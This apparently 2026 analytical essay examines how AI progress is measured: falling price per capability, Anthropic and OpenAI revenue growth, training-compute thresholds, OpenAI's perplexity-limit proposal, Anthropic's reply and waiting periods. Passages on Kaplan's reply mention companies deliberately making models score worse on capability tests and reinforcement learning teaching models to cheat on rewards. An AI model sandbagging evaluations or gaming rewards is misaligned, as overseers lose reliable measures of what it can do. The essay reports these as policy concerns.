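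Other 2026 estimates are higher than 13-fold a year. CatalystNeuro, a software consultancy, used measured costs per task and found in August that the price of a given level of capability had fallen about 30-fold in a year. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the fall in the cost of running the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at about 73-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is therefore a moderate estimate of how fast the price per question or task falls. There is strong evidence that the price falls at least several-fold a year, but the exact rate depends on the benchmark, the score and the dates.

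### "Six times faster than compute"

Roodman and Bye state that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than compute, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples are ratios of logarithmic rates, so "six times faster than compute" means that compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. A reader could instead divide 13 by 6 and conclude that compute became about 2.2 times cheaper each year.

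The battery figures confirm this. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is 1.15x a year. The ratio of logarithms, ln 13 / ln 1.15, is about 18, the number Roodman and Bye give. The ratio of the yearly factors, 13/1.15, is only about 11. TechSpot also reports that the cost of compute fell by a factor of hundreds of billions over roughly 60 years. Here too, the ratio is about six only if one divides logarithms.

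| Technology | Period | Rate of AI's fall divided by this one | Implied fall per year | Time for the price to halve | Ratio of yearly factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance | 2021–2026 | 1 | 13x | 3.2 months | 1 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 1.9x | 13 months | 7 |
| Compute | 1940–2001 | 6 | 1.53x | 19 months | 8.5 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 1.15x | 4.9 years | 11 |
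| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 1.05x | 15 years | 12 |

Dividing logarithms is the right method. With yearly factors, AI would seem only 13 times faster than a technology whose price never fell.

One weakness of the comparison is that the compute series ends in 2001, but this makes little difference. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of roughly 1.5x a year, which is close to the older rate.

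The short length of the AI series matters more. The battery rate is an average over 33 years, while the AI rate comes from performance levels that are mostly no more than a few years old, and the price of a level falls fastest when it is new. If the price fell 4.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measures two years after a level first appears, AI would be getting cheaper about 3.6 times as fast as compute instead of six times. That would still be faster than every other technology in the table, including DNA sequencing on average, though not DNA sequencing at its quickest.

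The goods being priced also differ. A kilowatt-hour of battery storage is equally useful in any year, but the price of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond matters less once customers expect 95%. Developers can also tune new models to a well-known exam, which lowers the price of a score without lowering the price of similar work elsewhere. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for AI's market cost and for comparisons with other technologies, and they consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact.

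### Subsidies and the cost of checking

Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen partly because subsidies grew. Lehr expected the price curve to be much flatter if Epoch AI added the losses back.

A constant subsidy would not affect the rate, however. If providers always charged half of their costs, prices and costs would fall equally fast. Costs would fall much more slowly than prices only if the subsidy grew a great deal. For example, if providers covered their costs in 2023 but charged only a tenth of them three years later, costs would have fallen 6x a year instead of 13x. Open-weight models offer a partial check, since the companies that host them compete on price and have less reason to sell at a loss for years. Gundlach and colleagues found that the prices of these models fell about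 4.6x a year on both GPQA Diamond and mathematics, so cheaper technology probably explains most of the decline. But their data cover a different period from Epoch AI's, and no one has recalculated the 13x with providers' losses included.

Another reader, Mira, argued that a benchmark price omits much of the cost of real work, including repeated attempts, the software around the model and the person who approves the result. Mira expected the price of a completed and checked task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

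Suppose a task needs $1 of AI and $5 of a person's time to check the result. If the price of the AI falls 13-fold, the total cost falls about 15%, from $6 to $5.08. Even free AI would save only another 8 cents. A more reliable model could save $2.50 by halving the checking time, but that gain would not appear in the price of a benchmark score.

There is still little data on the cost of finished work. Zhu's index of prices per completed task shows no clear fall, but it takes token counts that Artificial Analysis measured once, in mid-2026, and applies them to earlier months. It also includes only 14 of the 87 models on the price frontier in Epoch AI's data. Zhu therefore does not treat it as a test of the 13-fold fall. A proper test would require several years of data on the tokens, failed attempts and checking time for the same kinds of work.

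## Revenue growth read as progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

Because there is so little data on the cost of finished work, some researchers look at what customers spend on AI. In spring 2026 Todd asked whether AI progress had begun to accelerate, and called revenue the "benchmark" that is hardest to game. A developer can tune a model to a well-known exam, but a business that spends more on AI has probably found it more useful. Revenue also has a true zero, so doubling is meaningful for revenue in a way that it isn't for an index score.

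Todd found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annualized 8x in early 2026. On a logarithmic scale, growth was 1.8 times as fast in early 2026 as in 2024. Todd did not take this as proof that the technology was improving faster. OpenAI was growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total would speed up as Anthropic's share rose. After also reviewing benchmark scores, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, Todd thought it was too early to tell. One thing to watch was whether Anthropic would keep growing at its own rate or slow to OpenAI's once it earned most of the total.

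### Two companies growing at steady rates

Suppose one company has revenue of 5 and grows 3x a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows 10x.

| | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 6 | |
| After 1 year | 15 | 10 | 25 | 4.2x |
| After 2 years | 45 | 100 | 145 | 5.8x |
| After 3 years | 135 | 1,000 | 1,135 | 7.8x |

The total's growth factor is an average of 3 and 10, weighted by each company's share of revenue at the start of the year. The faster-growing company's share rises from 17% to 40% and then to 69%, so the average moves closer to 10 each year, even though neither company's own growth factor changes.

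The real companies resemble this example. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had grown about 3.4x a year and Anthropic about 10x a year since each first reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The next table compares that total's growth with how fast it would have grown if both companies had kept to Epoch AI's rates throughout. The last row adds about $50 billion for OpenAI to an estimate of $80 billion for Anthropic from Sacra's investment research page *Anthropic*.

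| Period | Growth of combined run rate, annualized | Growth if both companies had kept to steady rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1x | 3.7x |
| 2025 | 4.7x | 4.4x |
| 2026 to August | 7.5x | 5.1x |
| 2026 to end of October | 5.8x | 5.3x |

On these figures, the change in shares explains somewhat less than a third of the acceleration visible in August and about four fifths of the smaller acceleration visible by the end of October. The second fraction is uncertain, because an error of $5 billion in the estimate for Anthropic would change it to two thirds or to the whole.

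The rest of the acceleration came from Anthropic, whose growth sped up for a few months. Its run rate reached $65 billion at the end of July, almost twice what growth of 10x a year from $9 billion would have produced. Its growth then slowed to about the same rate as OpenAI's, at least for the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

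### A tripling that became "80-fold"

Todd also mentions that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81x in the first three months of 2026. It had tripled in one quarter, and 3^4 is 81. Annualizing raises any error in the quarterly multiple to the fourth power. Anthropic's announced run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, a 3.3-fold increase that annualizes to more than 120x.

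If Anthropic's revenue had grown 81x over the full year, it would have reached $729 billion by the end of December. That is about four times the $175 billion that You and Bye cite for the whole generative AI industry in June. Todd thought the pace was unlikely to last because there was not enough computing power to serve that many customers.

Writers soon repeated the number without its time period. A June article in Fortune (2026) mentions an "80-fold increase in annualized revenue", which a reader could easily take to mean that the run rate had risen 80-fold. InterCapital, an investment site, wrote that the business had grown 80-fold "in the first quarter alone", right after listing run rates that had a little more than tripled.

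The annualized growth rate of Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on the period measured. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue figures from the company's securities filing of $1,382 million for the third quarter of 2025, $11,555 million for the second quarter of 2026 and $16,956 million for the third. Revenue grew 12.3x over the year. Growth in the last quarter alone was equivalent to 4.6x a year, and growth in the quarter before it to about 36x a year. Growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

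### Run rates and booked revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company books under accounting rules for a period that has ended. Anthropic recognized nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, but its run rate at the end of that year was $9 billion. Neither figure is wrong. If revenue grows steadily by a factor *g* a year,

run rate at year's end / revenue for the year = ln *g* / (1 − 1/*g*)

The ratio of a company's year-end run rate to its revenue for that year is about 1.6 if it grows 3x a year and 2.6 if it grows 10x, so comparing run rates instead of annual revenue favours the faster-growing company. Anthropic's ratio was only about 2 because its growth slowed in the second half of 2025, to 7x a year from July onwards by Epoch AI's estimate.

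No accounting standard defines a run rate. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI combines subscription income with a projection of usage, as Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Its run rate rose 77% during the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue that quarter was nearly 50% higher than in the previous one. At those rates, the run rate would grow almost 10x in a year and quarterly revenue about 5x. Two months later the run rate was still roughly $50 billion, about 20% below the company's plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

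Revenue is hard to game in that someone has to pay, but a company can choose which weeks to extrapolate from and when to announce the result. In *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers complained that both companies habitually quote monthly or annualized figures, and called for proper financial disclosure instead. Anthropic has now provided that in its filing, though its figures for 2026 are unaudited.

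### Gross and net sales through cloud partners

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell part of their service through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can book the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) notes in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both methods comply with US accounting rules. The methods reflect different views of who controls the relationship with the customer.

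Mills reported in late September that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion, calculated by Anthropic's method to give investors a direct comparison. When the *Financial Times* reported on October 8 that the figure was just under $50 billion by OpenAI's own method, technology shares fell, although OpenAI's customers were paying no less than before. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 1.25% that day and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%.

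The choice between the gross and net methods affects the level of the run rate far more than its growth. OpenAI's run rate grew more than 70% over the quarter by the gross method and 77% by the net one. Mixing the two methods distorts growth. Comparing the net run rate of about $28 billion at the start of July with the later gross figure of $70 billion would have shown growth of 2.5x in a quarter, or 38x annualized.

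The choice between gross and net revenue also affects the date on which Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Peers compared Anthropic's $30 billion in April with OpenAI's $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, and concluded that Anthropic was ahead. If OpenAI's gross figure was then 1.4 times its net figure, as it was in September, OpenAI was still slightly ahead with about $34 billion gross. By late May, when Anthropic reached $47 billion, it was probably ahead by either method.

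### Revenue growth without better models

Price affects revenue directly. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had bought just as much without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, or 5.3x instead of 4.6x when annualized. A price increase has the opposite effect, and sellers can charge more when computing power is scarce. Todd noted that the cost of renting chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% annually.

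Scarce chips also limit how much a company can sell. If customers want more than it can serve, getting more chips raises revenue even when the model stays the same. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Without that compute, some customers would probably have had to wait.

Sales effort is harder to separate from quality. OpenAI has worked harder to win business customers over the past year, and its enterprise run rate rose 107% in the third quarter, faster than the company as a whole. It also sells advertising, and that revenue depends on the size of its audience. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers spent around nine times as much as a year earlier. A bigger sales force could not produce that figure just by finding new customers, but existing customers may have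 moved some of this spending from a competitor.

When a customer switches from one supplier to another, one company grows and the other shrinks, while total spending stays the same. But if the customer buys through a cloud provider and switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, the two companies' combined reported revenue rises by the provider's cut, because Anthropic counts that cut as revenue and OpenAI does not.

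### Better models without revenue growth

Customers compare the models on sale at the same time, so a company can improve its models and still lose business to a rival that improves faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models did worse in practice relative to others. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and claims that usage dips in summer. METR estimates that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. During that period, Anthropic's revenue growth rose sharply, then fell by two thirds within a quarter.

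An unreleased model can greatly raise a company's capabilities while bringing in almost no revenue. Claude Mythos Preview was well above the trend on Anthropic's index in April 2026, but Anthropic had not yet fully released it when Todd wrote.

Differences in revenue between companies also don't measure differences in capability. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although one of the best Chinese models was only about seven months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2025. Falling prices for older levels of performance add to this mismatch.

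### Forecasting from revenue

Revenue trends have been useful for forecasting revenue. Epoch AI extrapolated both companies' revenue growth and expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI around mid-2026, while warning that such rapid growth often slows. Anthropic overtook OpenAI slightly earlier than that. The same extrapolations came within about 10% of the companies' combined run rate at the end of October, but only because Anthropic was above its trend and OpenAI was below it.

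Revenue growth is hard to read as progress in capability because revenue can keep growing after the models stop improving. You and Bye distinguish progress from diffusion, the spread of existing models to more users and tasks. They expect that if progress stopped tomorrow, diffusion would still raise revenue for some time. Diffusion can also produce a sudden burst of revenue growth when models become good enough for a popular use. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023 after ChatGPT's launch, then grew more slowly in 2024, by about 3x. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a similar burst after Claude Opus 4.5.

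They also calculate that six more years of tripling would make the frontier companies' revenue as large as today's world economy. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it means that within six years either growth slows or AI transforms the economy. At Todd's 8x a year, the same calculation gives a little over three years, and at Anthropic's latest quarterly pace, about four and a half.

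A forecast of when AI will automate research needs evidence other than revenue about what models can do. Revenue affects such a forecast mainly by paying for chips, and spending on compute grows more slowly than revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending grows 4x a year.

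## Rules and proposals that limit AI by a measured quantity

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, and California also uses a developer's revenue. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested prediction error instead, and Anthropic's chief executive suggested a waiting period. A draft bill in the US Congress would limit how fast capabilities grow.

### Thresholds in training compute

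Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. It places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

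A developer may exceed any of these thresholds if it accepts the duties that follow, so none of them is a cap. The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten. At the growth rate of 5x a year that Epoch AI reports, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months.

Lawmakers had practical reasons for choosing compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. An inspector can check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run. The threshold also spares small developers, including most universities and start-ups, because reaching it costs so much. If each chip sustains 4×10^14 FLOP/s, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an illustrative $2 an hour.

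The weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep getting more performance from the same 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 3x a year since Biden's order, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model of October 2023 with about 4×10^24 FLOP three years later. At 10x a year, 10^23 FLOP would be enough. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed threshold. The threshold therefore covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, while missing models trained with less compute that have the abilities that worried lawmakers.

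Some of the best models may already fall below the compute threshold in California's SB 53. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Grok 4, by comparison, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. It is unclear how many of the Claude models fall below the threshold, because the law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while McCandlish's figure covers a single training run.

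The thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses while it answers. For the first reasoning models, that extra compute was equivalent to perhaps a tenfold increase in training compute on some benchmarks. That equals the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, and longer reasoning can have a larger effect.

Both laws allow for corrections. The European Commission can change its threshold, and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Compute still works reasonably well as a first filter for deciding whose models deserve a closer look, but it would work much worse as a limit on what models can do.

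### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure closer to the result of training. He wants AI companies to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross a limit until they understand their models well enough and have better tools for monitoring them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

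Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30. They want companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, and to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

A language model predicts text one token at a time. To test it, a researcher looks up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the errors:

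average error = average of −ln p

perplexity = exp(average error)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%, its errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which average 1.46, and its perplexity is 4.3. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens each time. If a better model reduces the average error on some text from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from 7.39 to 6.69. A perfect predictor has an error of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

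The average error is also called loss or log-perplexity, and people often drop the "log". Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 to under 0.8, but these are log-perplexities, since a perplexity can't be lower than 1. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. As perplexities, these are 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. A law that restricted models with a "perplexity" below 0.8 would therefore apply to no model if read literally.

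### The choice of text and tokens

Perplexity depends on the test text. Computer code is more repetitive than a novel, so the same model usually has a lower perplexity on code. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training.

Perplexity also depends on how the developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total error of 500. If the first model cuts the passage into 250 tokens, its average error per token is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.39. If the second uses longer tokens and needs only 200, its average error is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.18. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) makes this one of its main objections to the proposal. A simple remedy is to divide the total error by the number of characters or bytes instead, which gives both models a score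 of 0.5 per character.

The choice of text is harder to fix. Comparing companies would require everyone to use the same passages, but a developer can train on them once they circulate. If each company keeps its own secret text, the results are not comparable. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic stressed when it published the curve in December that readers could compare only its shape with OpenAI's, not its height. An outside body could test every model on a secret text, but companies would have to give that body access to their unfinished models.

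Models do better on text that resembles their training data, even if that text is secret. Because of this problem, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, could not use losses on one fixed dataset to fairly compare small models they had trained on public data from different years, so they used multiple-choice benchmarks instead. At 10^19 FLOP, better data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If data matter that much, a falling loss on OpenAI's code could be partly due to OpenAI now training on more code.

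Toby Ord raised the concern that the choice of code could distort the whole trend in OpenAI's chart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight models' perplexities on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rise and fall together. This makes such a distortion less likely, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

### The case for perplexity

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good text predictor. If that is right, prediction error measures something close to the source of models' abilities. Unlike benchmarks, it has no ceiling that models soon reach. Developers can also measure it before a model is finished.

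Perplexity also reflects gains that a compute threshold misses. If a company discovers a method that halves the compute it needs, it can train a better model while staying under a FLOP threshold, but the model's lower loss still shows up in its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the X user Tenobrus, who says perplexity is a step in the right direction because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from better use of compute. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes.

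Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is impressed by how well log-perplexity still tracks models' apparent real-world performance. But a regulator cannot work out from a correlation where to set the limit. Mowshowitz cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's axis. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but this is an informed guess, because equal steps in loss need not bring equal gains in ability.

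A company could also reach a limit of 0.70 much sooner than it expects. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old one.

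The ratio is so high mainly because the earlier slope was so shallow, but a reader could easily misread it as "AI is progressing seven times as fast at OpenAI". Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although almost three years of rapid progress separate them. Nearly all of OpenAI's improvement in that period came after pretraining.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

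One problem with limiting AI by loss is that loss doesn't include the effect of reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results on tasks. Anthropic supported this point with its own capability index, the AECI. The table combines scores from 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) with losses from 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

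| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025, and at that pace a 22-point gain takes about a year and a half. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. That comparison depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if the index's points are not evenly spaced. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

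Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero, yet it could still be highly capable. A subtler trick would be to train a model to put half of its probability on a meaningless extra token at every step. The loss on every real token would then rise by ln 2, or 0.69, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5's. The company would block the extra token when customers use the model.

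An inspector would catch that trick but might miss some of the others. Other capability tests, including Anthropic's, have the same problem as perplexity, because a company has a motive to make its model underperform once a high score is a reason to stop development. Compute is safer in this respect because an inspector can count chips without relying on the model's behaviour.

Kaplan also objects that companies with a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier, because a model that learns to maximize rewards may learn to cheat. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the time under a cap to find better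 training methods.

How much a cap would slow progress is partly a question for data, and Ivanov has tried to answer it. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted

ECI = a + b · (log-perplexity) + c · (release date)

where a, b and c are constants. The constant c gives the yearly gain among models with equal perplexity. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so 52% of the pace would remain if perplexity stopped falling. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

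At half speed, time horizons on METR's scale would still grow about 2.6x a year under the cap, instead of 6.3x, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 ECI points equal one doubling of the horizon. The cap could well slow progress less than this, since Ivanov's models come from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining too. With pretraining improvements blocked, companies would probably move staff and chips to reinforcement learning. Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models, but points out that halving the pace would still be better than doing nothing.

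Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki wrote of perplexity "and other measurements", so his proposal isn't quite that. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two chief scientists disagree less than the headlines suggest, but neither has named a number at which a company should stop.

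### Waiting periods and the six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to limit the use of new models by calendar time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this "speed limit" among Amodei's principles for legislation. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

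Days are a good unit for enforcement because everyone measures them the same way and no company can change the count by tuning its models. But the rule applies only to a "much stronger" model, so it still needs some measure of capability to determine when to start counting.

A waiting period of 60 days doesn't slow progress by 60 days, because research continues with the old model. If the new model would have made research faster by a factor r, then

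days of progress lost = length of the wait · (1 − 1/r)

With r at 1.09, a developer that waits 60 to 90 days loses 5 to 7 days of progress. With r at 1.5, the loss is 20 to 30 days. The rule therefore has more effect when a new model speeds up research a lot, as Amodei wants.

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

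Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while 2 to 3 days is the delay to the date on which AI becomes dangerous. That date depends on much else. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, and other companies have not stopped.

An example with invented figures shows how 42 days can shrink this much. Suppose the run would have taken 90 days and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. After 42 more days of research, the same model needs about 12% less compute, so the run takes 11 days less and the model arrives 31 days late instead of 42. Researchers use the old model during those 31 days. If the new one would have made them 9% faster, the formula gives a loss of about 2.5 days.

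The result depends heavily on which model turns out to be dangerous. If it is the delayed model, the danger arrives 31 days later. If it is a model two or three generations on, the danger is postponed only to the extent that the delay slows research. Even if the postponement is small, the delay is useful because it gives Anthropic six weeks to work on security before the run begins.

### The SAFE AI Act's limit on growth

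The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress concerns a similar quantity, but it is company policy and calls for precautions rather than slower progress.

The phrase "how fast capabilities grow" doesn't specify a unit. If Congress doesn't choose one, the regulator will have to, and the choice will matter a great deal. For example, an order that companies halve their recent pace could require different things depending on the unit used to measure it.

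| Measure | Recent pace | Half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best public ECI score | up 15 points a year | up 7.5 points a year |
| Anthropic's AECI | up 29 points a year | up 14.5 points a year |
| METR's time horizon | up 10x a year | up 3.2x a year |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | down 0.156 a year | down 0.078 a year |

On the AECI, half the recent pace is roughly Anthropic's pace before October 2025. On log-perplexity, half the recent pace is still 3.5 times OpenAI's average from 2022 to early 2026. For the time horizon, the regulator would also have to specify that "half" applies to the number of doublings, because a company that halved the growth factor instead could keep increasing its time horizon 5x a year.

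The reference period also needs to be chosen carefully, because most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. A regulator might return to an older, slower pace, but this would achieve little if the limit used the wrong unit. For example, a limit of 0.022 a year on log-perplexity would still have allowed OpenAI to go from GPT-4o to o3.

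## What the cases have in common and how the errors change forecasts

A regulator who orders companies to halve their pace must first decide which pace to halve. Forecasters must also choose which pace to predict, and the options differ in almost every respect.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Change per year | Doubling time | Scale | Whose models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
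| Training compute | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 4x to 5x | 5 to 6 months | Ratio | Largest runs with a public estimate | Better algorithms, compute used to answer |
| Algorithmic efficiency | None agreed | About 3x | 7.6 months | Ratio | Language models, mainly pretraining | New abilities at the frontier |
| Time horizon | About a work week | 10x | 3.6 months | Ratio, in hours | Best public models | Messy work, high reliability |
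| ECI | 162.5 (June 2026) | Up 15 points | None | Interval at best | Best public models | Whatever benchmarks don't test |
| AECI | About 161 (April 2026) | Up 29 points | None | Interval at best | Anthropic's, some unreleased | The rest of the industry |
| Price at fixed performance | $0.0004 a question for 75% on GPQA Diamond | Down 13-fold | Halves in 3.2 months | Ratio | Cheapest from any developer | The frontier, the cost of checking |
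| Revenue | $17 billion a quarter | 12x | 3.3 months | Ratio | Anthropic's | Gains nobody has paid for yet |
| Labour uplift | 12x, from staff polls | Tripled in 7 months | 4.4 months | Ratio | Anthropic's internal models | Limits on chips |
| Log-perplexity | 0.76 | Down 0.156 | None | Equal steps need not be equal gains | OpenAI's | Everything after pretraining |

The rates for time horizon, price and revenue are all between 10x and 13x a year, so they can look like three measurements of the same thing despite their different units.

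### Six kinds of error

Most of the mistakes in the preceding cases belong to one of six kinds:

- An input read as an output. Satya Nadella's six-month doubling fits training compute, but *Computer Weekly* wrote in a headline that AI capabilities double every six months.
- Fixed performance read as the frontier. The Tom's Hardware headline about the crashing "price of AI" concerned the price of matching an existing score, while running the best available model on a benchmark has become more expensive.
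- A change in a rate read as a rate. METR found that Anthropic's index was climbing 1.9 times as steeply as before, which readers can easily mistake for models that became 1.9 times as capable in a year.
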